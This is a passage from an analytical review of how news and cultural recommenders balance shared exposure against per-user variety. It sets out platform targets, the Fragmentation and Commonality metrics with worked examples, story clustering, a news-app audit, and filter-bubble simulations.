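For most civic purposes, the right target is for readers to see coverage of the same events. Two people who have both read about "health" may have little to discuss if one read about a hospital closure and the other about a new diet. Vrijenhoek and colleagues write about readers seeing the same topics, but their Fragmentation score compares story chains, so in practice they are asking for shared events too. Few news organisations would say they want readers to share a viewpoint, but a political party's app might well aim for that.

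Floors are better than averages here because an average can hide readers who see no shared stories. If nine readers in ten see five shared stories and the tenth sees none, the average is still 4.5, which looks healthy. A floor of three shared events in a feed of 20 items also leaves the recommender 17 places to fill according to each reader's interests, as long as it meets the floor for variety. If all three shared events concern the same war, most of that variety has to come from the other 17 items.

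The floor for shared news should apply to a day or so, because people mostly talk about a story while it is fresh, and they can more safely assume that others have seen it if everyone gets it at about the same time. The floor for variety can apply to a longer period, such as a week. Someone who reads only about football from Monday to Friday, and about politics and science at the weekend, still has a fairly broad week, so an editor has little reason to interfere.

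In an earlier version of their paper, Vrijenhoek and colleagues similarly write that no single recommendation has to cover the full range of opinion, as long as all the recommendations together do. An editor who adopts this rule should apply it to each reader separately. Otherwise a site could show half its readers only supporters of a tax and the other half only opponents, and still look balanced overall.

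### Four platforms

The next table gives a possible starting target for four kinds of service. The figures are illustrative, and a service could reasonably choose others.

| Platform | What users should share | Floor for shared items | Floor for each user's variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public broadcaster | News events and a range of culture | Five events a day; one work from each chosen cultural category every three months | Six topics a week, with opposing views on the main dispute |
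| Subscription newspaper | News events | Three a day | Four topics a week |
| Social feed | Emergencies and elections | One labelled item on each such occasion | Some posts each week from outside the user's usual groups |
| Music service | Nothing by default | None | Something each month from outside the user's usual genres |

The broadcaster has the highest floors because of a principle called universality. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) uses the term to mean providing experiences that a whole population has in common. It identifies universality, diversity and citizenship as central to public service media, meaning organisations such as the BBC that are accountable to the public and often publicly funded. The media scholar Georgina Born, who co-wrote the paper, had argued earlier that a multicultural society needs its members to recognise one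 another's cultures but also needs some common experience.

Ferraro and colleagues want everyone to become familiar with work that many of them would otherwise miss, such as films by women or from outside the West. This is harder than providing common experience by showing everyone a broadcaster's most popular drama. Human editors would choose the categories, drawing on the judgement of people who know the field well. Their Commonality score measures how familiar the whole population has become with these categories, and it falls sharply if even one user misses out. They quote the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who thought that the quality of life of black and other ethnic minorities depended on the whole of society knowing more about black experience. A recommender that promoted films by black directors only to black viewers might please those viewers, but it would not help the rest of society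 learn about black experience.

A public broadcaster would probably start from the participatory or deliberative model for its news, but its legal form doesn't settle the choice. *Diversifying for Democracy* (Møller Hartley and Petrucci, 2024) cites research at three Dutch public service media organisations whose staff had very different conceptions of diversity. The choice of target also depends heavily on what people see outside the recommender. If nearly everyone watches the evening bulletin, the broadcaster's app can lower its minimum of shared content and concentrate on variety, but it can't do this if younger people use only the app. A broadcaster that works in several languages should count shared events rather than shared items, since its audiences will rarely watch the same report.

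A subscription newspaper has a narrower obligation, and its readers pay partly for editors' judgement and partly for depth on subjects they care about. Editors can provide the shared minimum at the top of the page, as they already do at Aftenposten and the Globe and Mail. Lower down, the paper can follow the liberal model and let what readers see vary with their interests. Helberger suggests a similar division, in which the front page provides the diverse selection and the recommender offers background and older articles on the same subject.

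The newspaper's floor for variety is modest because its readers have other sources. Møller Hartley and Petrucci point out that someone may read about politics on one site and sport on another, and that pushing unrelated subjects on them may only drive them away. This reasoning doesn't apply to a town's only newspaper. If its readers can't learn about the council or the hospital anywhere else, both floors should be higher. A financial paper for professionals could have a lower floor for variety, since its purpose is to maintain an expertise bubble. Any of these papers might raise the shared floor before an election. Helberger notes that even a liberal might then want a different balance between what people want to know and what they need to know.

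The liberal model is also a natural starting point for a social feed. A social network usually has no newsroom or civic mission, and people use it for many purposes unrelated to public affairs, so the company's duty to the population as a whole can be limited to raising the alarm. A much larger minimum of shared content would let one company set the agenda for millions of people, and Helberger treats such concentrated power over opinion as a serious threat under the liberal model itself. Overlap within the communities that users have joined is less dangerous and often more useful. Like Fraser, Helberger thinks that separate spaces can help marginalised people join forces and find the courage to speak out.

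If many people get most of their news from the feed, the operator has more reason to increase the minimum set of stories that everyone sees, because those people are unlikely to see them on a front page elsewhere. An operator could instead adopt the critical model and promote the voices of marginalised groups to everyone. To check whether this works, the operator might want detailed data on what members of those groups read. According to *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems*, the harm to privacy from collecting such data may outweigh the need for diversity.

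Most of these news targets don't apply to a music service, because songs seldom report events. If the purpose is enjoyment and discovery, the service can set a minimum for the variety each listener hears and no minimum for what listeners share. But Ferraro and colleagues extend their argument to commercial platforms for music, films and books, because recommendations to millions of individuals together influence a whole culture. They cite the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argues that a compassionate citizenry depends on access to varied works that engage people's emotions. A music service that accepted this argument would also set a minimum for listeners' shared exposure to categories chosen by editors.

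This argument is weaker than the one for sharing news. Someone who has never heard Malian guitar music can still vote sensibly, and a few songs may not increase their sympathy for Malians. A shared floor therefore seems reasonable for a publicly funded music service and optional for a commercial one. A podcast service needs both approaches, since the considerations for newspapers apply to its daily news programmes and those for music apply to its comedy.

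### Doubts about the whole approach

Some political theorists would object that a target like this turns a political conflict into a technical setting. Sax (2022), in *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, bases this objection on the work of Chantal Mouffe, the best-known theorist of agonism. Mouffe holds that some conflicts, such as the one between liberty and equality, have no rational solution. Any settlement therefore favours one side, and the winners tend to present it as what all reasonable people accept. On this view, democracy should keep conflict open rather than aim for consensus, while turning enemies into "adversaries", who attack each other's ideas but accept each other's right to take part.

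Sax argues that a recommender serving agonism should limit how much provocative material it promotes, because too much provocation can turn adversaries back into enemies. In a debate about Covid policy, he would include people who wanted to eliminate the virus, people who wanted to reopen the economy despite more deaths, and critics of the establishment. He would exclude material that portrayed those in power as criminals trying to harm the population. He concedes that somebody has to decide what to exclude, and that doing so is an exercise of power.

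Sax argues more broadly that better metrics can only be a partial answer. Relying on them means assuming that people who consume the right mixture of news will become better democratic citizens, and leaving the choice of mixture to people whom outsiders can't easily question. Journalists, engineers and business managers may want different things from the same recommender, and readers can't see whose preferences prevailed or why.

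Sax doesn't reject metrics, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues agree with part of his criticism, since they warn that formulas can't resolve disputes about contested social concepts. The agonist argument is strong against treating a target as settled but much weaker against having one at all. A recommender without a written target still maximises whatever its engineers chose, and critics have less to argue with. A company that publishes its floors and the reasons for them, and revises them after criticism, does part of what Sax wants.

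Møller Hartley and Petrucci instead ask whether researchers have simply assumed that diversity is the cure. They analysed 57 articles on diversity in news recommenders, published between 2011 and 2024. The earlier computer science articles mostly treated diversity as a way to stop users getting bored. After 2018, more articles presented it as a protection for democracy, but usually still measured it as a range of topics or of positions between left and right. The sample can't show how common the assumption is among all researchers, because Møller Hartley and Petrucci found the articles by searching for the word "diversity", and people who write about diversity are likely to think it matters.

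Their main argument doesn't depend on the sample. Varied feeds can leave readers with few issues in common, and may even make them lose track of the most important ones. This is a good reason to set separate minimums for shared items and for variety. They also object that the field focuses too much on hard political news, and cite work on how lighter stories let people talk about shared values. An editor could reasonably use one of the day's shared slots for a football final or a scandal that everyone will discuss.

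There is also little evidence that diversity does any civic good. Even *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025), which proposes a way of diversifying news, describes the evidence that diversification encourages democratic participation as limited. The floor for variety may therefore have no civic benefit. A modest floor would do readers little harm in that case, but one that displaced half of what they wanted to read would need much better evidence.

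The remaining worry is that a company can pick whichever model suits its revenue. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that no model is inherently better than another and leave the choice to the company. They also allow it to adapt a model for practical reasons or to suit its mission, for instance by replacing equal space for opinions with a balance of background and opinion pieces. A business that earns money from clicks will find the liberal model convenient, because giving people more of what they click on can look like respect for their autonomy.

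Under the liberal model, however, Helberger accepts a diet of cat videos only if it results from people's own choices, and notes that recommenders can misread what users want. A liberal recommender must also be independent of advertisers and political parties, avoid manipulating its users, and let them understand and adjust what it selects. A company that gives users no practical way to correct its guesses does not meet this standard, even if its feeds closely match their past behaviour.

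## Measuring how alike and how varied users' feeds are

To set separate targets for how much readers' feeds overlap and how varied each feed is, a publisher needs a way to measure both. Researchers have proposed many formulas, and two of them can rank the same feeds in opposite orders, so an editor needs to know what a score measures before using it to guide decisions.

### Means and variances

Anwar and colleagues give every item a position on a line. In their simulation the line represents genre, but it could also represent political viewpoint. For each user, they calculate the mean and the variance of the positions of everything the user consumed. They then combine the users' figures:

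- *between-user diversity = variance of the users' means*
- *within-user diversity = mean of the users' variances*
- *filter bubble effect = between-user diversity ÷ within-user diversity*
- *homogeneity = 1 ÷ √(between-user diversity² + within-user diversity²)*

The table shows four possible pairs of feeds for two people who each read two articles. Each article's viewpoint is scored from −4 (far left) to 4 (far right). The last column adds a simpler measure, Jaccard overlap, which is the number of articles both people read divided by the number that at least one of them read.

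| Pair | First reader | Second reader | Between | Within | Filter bubble effect | Homogeneity | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | −2, −1 | 1, 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 9 | 0.44 | 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| C | −2, 2 | −2, 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| D | −3.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 3.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0 |

In pair A, the readers' means are −1.5 and 1.5. Each is 1.5 from the overall mean of 0, so between-user diversity is 1.5², or 2.25. Every article is 0.5 from its own reader's mean, so within-user diversity is 0.5², or 0.25. The ratio of between-user to within-user diversity is 9.

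The filter bubble effect is 0 for both B and C because the two readers have the same mean, which makes the numerator zero. But the readers in B get only articles from the mild centre, while those in C each get one article from the left and one from the right. An editor who looked only at the ratio would have no reason to prefer C.

Homogeneity can rank groups of readers in the opposite order from the overlap in what they read. The readers in C read exactly the same articles and those in A have none in common, yet homogeneity is 0.25 for C and 0.44 for A. Jaccard overlap is 1 for C and 0 for A. C has the lower homogeneity score because its readers read widely. Anwar and colleagues intend this, since they think of homogenisation as strongest when everybody reads from the same narrow range. The score therefore measures how concentrated all the reading is, and a researcher who wants to know whether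 people read the same things should use a different measure.

They defend the formula by comparing it with a more natural one, 1 divided by the standard deviation of everything that everyone consumed. The two had a correlation of 0.93 across their seven recommendation algorithms. But the more natural measure has the same problem. When everyone reads the same number of items, the variance of the whole pool is between-user diversity plus within-user diversity, so wide reading lowers the score. The score is 0.63 for A and 0.5 for C. No measure based only on everyone's pooled reading can separate variety within each user's reading from differences between users.

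Homogeneity also depends on the units. If a researcher relabels the viewpoint scale to run from −8 to 8, every variance quadruples. The filter bubble effect stays the same, but homogeneity falls to a quarter of its old value although nobody has read anything different.

Between-user diversity also needs a measure of overlap beside it, since readers with the same mean may have no articles in common.

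### Counting shared items

Jaccard overlap needs only a list of what each person saw or read, not positions on a scale. Averaging it over pairs of users gives a figure for a whole service. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) does this for recommended lists, and measures within-user diversity by category entropy. To calculate entropy, one multiplies each category's share of a feed by the logarithm of that share, adds up the results and reverses the sign. With logarithms to base 2, an all-football feed has an entropy of 0 and one split evenly over four categories has an entropy of 2. If each user's feed narrows to a different niche, entropy falls but overlap does not rise.

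The level of Jaccard overlap means little by itself because it depends partly on how many items there are to choose from. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), average overlap is much higher in data from Amazon than in data from the music site Last.fm, because Last.fm has a larger and more fragmented range of items. Two people who each pick ten items at random from a catalogue of 20 will have an average overlap of about 0.33, compared with about 0.005 if the catalogue has 1,000. A news site that publishes twice as many articles as last year may see overlap fall even if its recommender hasn't changed, so it should compare the figure with what random picks from the same day's articles would give.

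For news, Jaccard overlap is often too strict as well. Two readers who get different reports of the same budget have no overlap by this measure. It also ignores order, although a shared story is much more likely to give two readers something to talk about if it is at the top of both their pages than at the bottom.

### Fragmentation

Vrijenhoek and colleagues deal with both problems. They replace each article with the story chain it belongs to, and then compare the ranked lists of stories. They rejected an older measure, Kendall's tau distance, which counts the pairs of items that two lists put in opposite orders. It doesn't suit lists with few items in common, and it treats a disagreement at the bottom as seriously as one at the top. Their choice was rank-biased overlap:

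*rank-biased overlap = (1 − s) × (A₁ + s × A₂ + s² × A₃ + …)*

*Fragmentation = 1 − rank-biased overlap*

Here A₁ is the agreement between the two lists at the first rank, A₂ is their agreement over the first two ranks, and so on. Agreement is the number of stories the lists share divided by the number of ranks compared. The setting s, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights shrink.

Take one reader whose top stories are (a, b, c) and another whose top stories are (a, c, d), with s at 0.5.

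| Ranks compared | Stories in common | Agreement | Weight | Agreement × weight |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | a | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1–2 | a | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1–3 | a, c | 0.667 | 0.125 | 0.083 |

The last column adds up to 0.708. The weights add up to only 0.875 because the formula assumes infinite lists and these stop at three ranks. Dividing 0.708 by 0.875 corrects for this and gives an overlap of 0.81, so Fragmentation is about 0.19. Without the correction, even two identical lists of three stories would have a Fragmentation of 0.125.

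Fragmentation is low here because the same story leads both lists. If the lists were (b, c, a) and (d, c, a), the readers would still share two stories out of four, but the score would rise to 0.76. The score also depends on s. With s at 0.9, the original lists score 0.27. With s at 0.5, everything below the tenth rank carries only about 0.1% of the weight, so 0.5 is a poor choice for measuring a feed of 20 items. *D-RDW*, for example, calculates its diversity scores on each user's top 20. An editor who wants readers to share at least three events should count the shared events, because no value of Fragmentation corresponds to that minimum.

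Many pages don't show items in a clear order, for example where three teasers sit side by side. Analysts used to break such ties at random or by an arbitrary rule, such as the document's number. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi, 2024) shows that treating these items as tied can change the score substantially, and gives versions of the formula that handle ties this way.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues average Fragmentation over every pair of users to get one figure for a whole service. A thousand users make 499,500 pairs and a million make about 500 billion, so a large service would have to use a sample of pairs. The average can also hide a split into two isolated camps, the pattern that people worry about most. If half of a site's readers all see one list and the other half all see a completely different one, average Fragmentation is about 0.5. It is also 0.5 if every reader's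 list overlaps by half with every other reader's. A chart of the scores for individual pairs would distinguish the two cases, because only the split site would have one cluster at 0 and another at 1.

Two papers that report "Fragmentation" may not have calculated the same thing. According to *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, a later framework put the original diversity scores into a consistent form that accounts for ranking. *Democratizing News Recommenders* uses a framework of this kind but omits the discount for lower positions, because it studies diversity regardless of rank.

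### How software finds the stories

Most researchers sort articles into stories by clustering, which groups similar articles without labels. They do this because a large site publishes too much for staff to sort by hand, and software trained on past labels has trouble with new events.

The software first turns each article into a list of numbers. The simplest method, TF-IDF, counts the article's words and gives more weight to those that are rare in other articles. Newer methods use a language model to produce an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings even if they use different words. The software then groups articles whose numbers are close. In hierarchical clustering, for instance, each article starts as its own group, and the software keeps merging the most similar groups until the remaining ones are too far apart. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest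 comparing articles only within a moving three-day window, because most stories are over by then and comparing every article with every other would take too long.

Polimeno and colleagues tested how much the method matters. They used 1,031 American articles that people had already sorted into seven events, such as the Irish abortion vote and a dam disaster in Brazil. They then simulated 1,000 readers, each with seven articles, in three scenarios. In the first, every reader covers all seven events. In the second, readers divide into groups that each follow a single event. In the third, 70% of readers cover five events, 15% cover two and 15% cover all seven.

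| How articles were grouped | Everyone follows every event | Each group follows one event | Mixture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| By people | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Word counts, graph-based clustering (the original method) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Embeddings, hierarchical clustering | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, density-based clustering | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Word counts, density-based clustering | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

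Even with perfect labels, the score for seven equal, separate groups is 0.85 rather than 1, because about one in seven random pairs of readers are in the same group and overlap completely.

The original method barely distinguishes readers who follow everything from readers who follow one event each. In the last row, the software split the articles into 868 clusters, so nearly every article became its own story and readers seemed to have almost nothing in common. Another method in the test made the opposite mistake by putting all but two articles into one cluster, which made readers look alike and brought Fragmentation to about 0.01 or less in every scenario.

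Hierarchical clustering of embeddings matched the human labels best, but it still gave 0.31 when the right answer was 0. Subtracting 0.31 from every result would not fix this, because the same method was almost exactly right for the separate groups. The error also makes changes look smaller, so a fall from 0.85 to 0 would appear as a fall from 0.87 to 0.31, about two-thirds of its true size. Polimeno and colleagues advise comparing scores rather than reading them literally. An editor can say that one group of readers is more fragmented than another, but not that a score of 0.3 is low. The comparison only works if both scores come from the same software. A site that switched from hierarchical to density-based clustering could see its score halve without any change to its feeds.

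Hierarchical clustering also made more mistakes on some events than on others. It misplaced 55 of the 152 articles about the WikiLeaks trials but only one of the 126 about the data breach at the credit agency Equifax. It confused some articles with other stories about leaked data. Other errors were in the test data, because a news outlet had apparently reused old web addresses and the researchers had downloaded articles about the war in Ukraine under the wrong labels. The test also used seven large events, which are easier to sort than the hundreds of small and overlapping stories in an ordinary day's news.

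Later work suggests improvements. *Real-time News Story Identification* (2025) also found word counts poor at grouping articles, though good at spotting outliers, which are articles that belong to no larger story. It recommends using the names of people, places and organisations to remove outliers, then ignoring those names when grouping the remaining articles. Hanley and Durumeric (2025), in *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings*, address how broadly to define a story. Their embeddings give coarser or finer similarity depending on which part of the list of numbers the software uses, so it can sort the same articles into single stories, wider narratives and broad themes. An editor could then calculate Fragmentation at each level, which matters because readers who share themes but not stories would need a different remedy from readers who share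 neither. The method also works across languages, so it could help a broadcaster whose audiences follow the same events in different languages.

### Commonality

Fragmentation doesn't depend on what the shared stories are about, whereas the Commonality score of Ferraro and colleagues applies to a chosen category, such as films from West Africa. The calculation has four steps:

1. Go down one user's recommended list and work out, at each position, what fraction of all the films in the category has appeared so far.
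2. Allow for the user losing patience. If the chance of going on from one film to the next is γ, the chance of stopping at position k is (1 − γ) × γ^(k−1).
3. Average the fractions from step 1, weighted by the chances from step 2. This is the user's familiarity with the category, which the formula treats as a probability.
4. Multiply the familiarity scores of all the users together.

Suppose the category contains two films, ranked first and third in a long list, and γ is 0.5. The user is certain to see the first film and has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of reaching the one in third place. The user's familiarity is therefore (1 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.625.

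Because Commonality multiplies users' familiarity scores, one neglected user can lower it sharply. Three users with familiarity scores of 0.5 each have a Commonality of 0.125. If their scores are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but Commonality falls to 0.049.

Commonality can be high even when users see different items. If half the users get one of the two West African films at the top of their list and half get the other, everyone can have a familiarity of 0.5 even though the two halves have no film in common. If a service instead recommends the same ten Hollywood films to everybody, Fragmentation is 0 and so is Commonality for West African film. A broadcaster that wants its audience to know a wider range of culture and to have shared things to discuss has to measure both Commonality and Fragmentation.

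Multiplying users' familiarity scores also makes Commonality fall as the number of users grows. Ten users with familiarity of 0.8 have a Commonality of 0.11, and 20 such users have 0.01, though each user gets the same service. Scores are therefore comparable only for the same set of users, unless an analyst takes the geometric mean, which removes the effect of the number of users. With thousands of users, the product is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so Ferraro and colleagues use its logarithm. Large categories are also difficult to measure, because a list of 20 songs can familiarise someone with only a small fraction of all the music made by women. Editors would do better to choose a short selection from such a category.

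One category with a much larger score can dominate an average across several, as Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content*. Their later version instead ranks the competing recommenders within each category and adds up the ranks. This works for choosing between algorithms but discards the size of the differences, so a broadcaster tracking its own progress should look at each category separately.

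Commonality may add less to existing scores than its definition suggests. The 2022 paper compared more than 20 recommenders on film ratings and found that those that predicted users' tastes best tended to have low Commonality, with a rank correlation of −0.45. The later version, which combined categories differently, found −0.21 for films, 0.07 for books and 0.45 for music, so Commonality does not generally conflict with accuracy. It also found correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 between Commonality and a standard measure of the variety in each user's list, so an ordinary variety score would have ranked the tested recommenders fairly similarly. Commonality should be most useful where a minority of users is missing out.

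### What users ask for, what they are shown and what they open

A narrow feed may be what a user wants. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* argues that the usual diversity scores can't distinguish a recommender that understands a user well from one that confines them. It proposes a test in which a language model plays the same set of users twice, once as people who deliberately explore and once as people who rely on the recommendations. The score is the number of categories the recommender shows to the explorers divided by the number it shows to the others, averaged over several rounds. If the explorers get 12 categories and the others get 8, the score is 1.5. A lower score is meant to indicate a stronger bubble.

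This is a sensible test of whether a feed responds when a user tries to change it, but a bad test of whether the feed is narrow. A service scores 1 whether it shows everybody all 12 categories or only football.

Researchers can also use real logs to separate the user's part from the recommender's. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) audited a mobile news app from January to June 2026, using 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. The audit distinguishes between the interests users selected in their profiles, the articles in their logged recommendation lists, and the articles they opened.

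Users' stated interests were a rough guide to what they clicked. Among 698 users with both a profile and clicks, 77% had listed the category they went on to click most. But when Park shuffled the lists of interests among users, the figure was still 62%, because many people choose the same popular categories. The Jaccard overlap between each user's stated categories and their three most-clicked ones averaged 0.23, compared with 0.16 after shuffling.

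The recommendation lists accounted for even less. Park could compare 11,440 clicks with a list from the same day, and only 11.3% of the clicked articles were on it. Lists of the same length drawn at random from that day's recommended articles would have contained 9.1%, and lists of the articles most often recommended to other users would have contained 9.5%. Nearly two-thirds of all clicks came through headline sections. Fragmentation calculated from this app's recommendation lists alone would therefore have described a small part of what people read.

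The audit's most useful lesson is that small samples look narrow whatever people choose, which can distort comparisons of variety. The largest category made up 37% of all recommended items but 69% of all clicks. This doesn't by itself show that users rejected the variety the app offered, because they had far fewer clicks than recommendations. Someone who sees 60 articles, ten from each of six categories, and opens three at random will cover between two and three categories on average, while someone who opens only one article can't cover more than one.

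Park corrected for this by comparing equal numbers of recommendations and clicks. For a user with eight clicks, Park drew eight of that user's recommended items at random, calculated their diversity, and repeated the draw 300 times. Before matching, the average gap in entropy between a user's recommendations and clicks was 0.288, on a scale from 0 to 1. After matching, it was 0.032 for users with at least five clicks and about 0.01 for those with at least ten, so most of the apparent narrowing came from the difference in counts.

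Some narrowing remained on a different measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares of each category. It is 1 for a feed with one category and 0.25 for an even split over four. Among the 251 users with the fullest records, the index was 0.082 higher for clicks than for matched recommendations, and the share of the largest category was about seven percentage points higher. The two measures differ partly because Park's entropy is relative to the number of categories that appear. A user with one football click and one politics click gets the maximum entropy of 1, as does someone who reads evenly across ten categories. The index would be 0.5 for the first user and 0.1 for the second, so it is better for checking whether people meet a minimum level of variety.

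These numbers come from one app and don't show what caused what. An article on a recommendation list may never have appeared on the user's screen, and the logs don't record whether a click came before or after that day's list. Users may not have read the articles they clicked on. The app kept only the current version of each profile, so some users may have already changed their stated interests to fit what they were reading. Park covers categories and publishers, not events or viewpoints.

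Park's audit has a larger gap for decisions about synchronising, because it compares each user's interests, recommendations and clicks with one another but never compares one user with another. It can therefore show how varied people's reading was, but not whether two users had read about the same events. Someone could find that out from the same logs by grouping the articles into stories.

### What to log

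Researchers can't work out most of this afterwards from a dataset that wasn't built for it. *RecSys Challenge 2024* (2024), which describes a contest for news recommendation algorithms, says that neither its dataset nor its metrics can show how far personalisation fragments a population, because that requires observing a live service over a longer period. Detailed logs also carry a risk, since a dated record of someone's reading may identify them even without a name. Park released none of the raw data for this reason, and a publisher should decide who may see its logs, and for how long, before it starts collecting them. The list below includes the records that Park recommends for future audits:

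- every item that came into view, in every part of the site or app, with its position and the time;
- the full pool of items available at that moment, so that analysts can calculate what chance would produce;
- every click, with its time and the part of the app it came from, and how long and how far the person read;
- each item's story, topic and publisher, and its viewpoint where people have checked the label;
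- which items editors placed on everyone's page;
- each user's stated interests, with the date of every change;
- the version of the ranking and clustering software in use.

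## What recommenders do by default in simulations

A publisher that has measured its readers' feeds still doesn't know how those feeds would have looked without the recommender. In a simulation, a researcher can run the same invented population with and without recommendations, for as many rounds as needed, but the results depend on how the researcher assumes people choose items.

The debate still centres on two older models, from 2019 and 2024. In both, ordinary recommendations make users more alike, but the models differ on whether each user's range widens. Newer simulations retrain the recommender during the run, let users' tastes change, or use a language model to simulate the users.

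### How people narrow their own range

Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, set out to explain a finding from 2014 that people who did not follow a film site's recommendations still watched an increasingly narrow range of films. In their model, an item's value to a user has two parts:

*value = personal taste + β × common value*

The common value is how good people in general find the item, and β sets how much this counts. If β is 0, other people's opinions don't help predict a person's own, whereas if it is large, everyone likes much the same things.

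Users learn an item's value only by trying it, but each trial also teaches them about similar items. Someone who has seen the action film *John Wick* has a good idea of whether they would enjoy the sequel, but has learned little about whether they would enjoy a costume drama. The model places items in a circle, with similar ones next to each other. The values of neighbours have a correlation of ρ, those of items two steps apart have a correlation of ρ², and so on. Each time, the user picks the untried item with the highest score:

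*score = expected value − ½ × risk aversion × variance*

The variance measures how unsure the user is about the item, so risk-averse users mark down items they know little about.

Aridor and colleagues give an example with four items, numbered 0 to 3 and arranged in a circle, so item 0 is next to items 1 and 3 and opposite item 2. At the start, the user expects a value of 0 from every item, with a variance of 1, and ρ is 0.5. The user tries item 0 first.

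| After trying item 0 | Items 1 and 3 (near) | Item 2 (far) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Variance | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Expected value if item 0 was worth 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Expected value if item 0 was worth −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Score after −0.5, with risk aversion of 1 | −0.63 | −0.59 |
| Score after −0.5, with risk aversion of 2 | −1.00 | −1.06 |

After a good experience, the nearby items have a higher expected value and a lower variance, so every user stays close to item 0. After a bad one, a user who doesn't mind risk chooses item 2, but a risk-averse user may prefer items 1 and 3, because a mildly disappointing item they can predict seems safer than an unfamiliar one. Items 1 and 3 score the same as item 2 when risk aversion is 4/3, and above that the user stays near the item they disliked. This threshold rises as the experience gets worse, and would be 8/3 if item 0 had been worth −1.

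### Adding a recommender that knows what is good

The full simulation has 200 items, and each user tries 20 of them, one at a time. For every combination of settings, Aridor and colleagues ran 100 populations of 100 users under three conditions. In the first, users had no recommendations. In the second, they had a recommender with data on every item's common value and on what each user expected to like, but not on the user's true tastes. In the third, an "oracle" always picked each user's best remaining item, which shows what users would choose if they had full information.

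Without recommendations, users' choices moved closer and closer together whenever similar items had correlated values. Risk aversion strengthened the effect. When the correlation was zero, users learned nothing about similar items from trying one, and their choices did not narrow under any of the conditions.

Recommendations counteracted the narrowing by pointing users to good items in parts of the circle they had never tried. But all users were pointed to the same good items, so the Jaccard overlap between them rose. It was even higher than with the oracle, which means users had more in common than their tastes justified. The recommendations reflected what people in general valued, but not how each user's tastes differed from that.

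Variety and enjoyment did not always go together. Aridor and colleagues measured a user's welfare as the average value of the items the user tried. Without a recommender, risk-neutral users with more varied histories tended to be worse off, probably because they jump across the circle after a disappointment and stay put after a success, so a varied history is often a sign of bad luck. Among highly risk-averse users, variety and welfare were unrelated without recommendations but rose together when users received recommendations. An editor therefore can't assume that a reader with a wide range is enjoying the site. Because welfare here means only enjoyment, the result doesn't count against an editor who wants variety for civic reasons.

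The model gives reason to judge a recommendation against what the user would have chosen without it. A fan of *John Wick* will probably like the sequel, but the fan had already guessed that. Recommending the sequel therefore scores well for accuracy without changing what the fan watches.

### The popularity feedback loop

Real recommenders have no list of true common values. They have to infer an item's quality from what people have consumed, and the 2024 simulation by Anwar and colleagues tests what difference that makes. In their model, genres and tastes are points on the same line, and each item also has a quality:

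*utility = quality − distance between the item's genre and the user's taste*

Most tastes and genres lie near the middle of the line. Users can judge an item's quality and genre only roughly, so they also use any information the service gives them. Each of the 1,000 users consumes one new item per round for 100 rounds. The service starts with 10 items and adds 5 per round.

Anwar and colleagues ran the simulation 15 times for each of seven algorithms. The table compares six of them with the seventh, a baseline that gives no information.

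| Information the service gives about each item | Between-user diversity | Within-user diversity |
|---|---|---|
| True genre | Higher | Lower |
| True genre and true quality | Higher | Lower |
| True quality | Lower | Higher |
| Number of people who have consumed it | Much lower | Little changed |
| The same number, giving more weight to similar users | Much lower | Little changed |
| Both of these numbers | Much lower | Little changed |

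Only the last three rows resemble real recommenders, and all three produce a feedback loop. Most users have tastes near the middle, so items near the middle are consumed more early on. The service then shows high numbers for those items, which persuades more people to choose them and raises the numbers further. Giving more weight to similar users, as collaborative filtering does, did not prevent this.

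An invented example shows why the loop moves people with unusual tastes the most. Two articles have the same quality, 100. The mainstream one has a genre of 0 and 700 previous readers, and the niche one has a genre of 18 and 40 previous readers. A reader whose taste is 20 would get a utility of 80 from the mainstream article and 98 from the niche one. If readers add 0.03 points for every previous reader, because a large audience usually means that an article is good, the mainstream article appears to be worth 101 and the niche one 99.2. The reader therefore picks the mainstream article and loses 18 points of utility. A reader whose taste is 0 would have picked it anyway and loses nothing.

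An article can have many readers because it is good or because it suits the majority, and only the first is a reason for someone outside the majority to read it. The number of readers therefore misleads people with niche tastes, who can't tell from it which reason applies. This is how the problem Chander complains about as "the Daily Them" could arise without anyone being prejudiced.

Within-user diversity changed little on average because two opposite changes partly cancelled out. Users near the middle consumed a narrower range, since the recommender kept suggesting items they were already close to. Niche users consumed a wider range because they began consuming mainstream items as well as niche ones. This wider range is a doubtful gain, since all of the widening was toward what everyone else was reading.

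### Whether one kind of diversity costs the other

Aridor and colleagues describe their result as a trade-off in which recommendations diversify what each user consumes but make users more alike. Anwar and colleagues reply that the trade-off is "not as direct" as earlier work assumed. In their results, one kind of diversity rises as the other falls in the baseline and the first three rows of the table. But the recommenders based on past consumption greatly reduce between-user diversity without widening the range each user consumes. Anwar and colleagues also designed two algorithms that change the two quantities in other combinations.

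They are right that within-user diversity and overlap between users can change independently, but less fair in suggesting that earlier studies overlooked within-user diversity. Aridor and colleagues measured it as the average distance between the items each user consumed, and they measured overlap between users separately.

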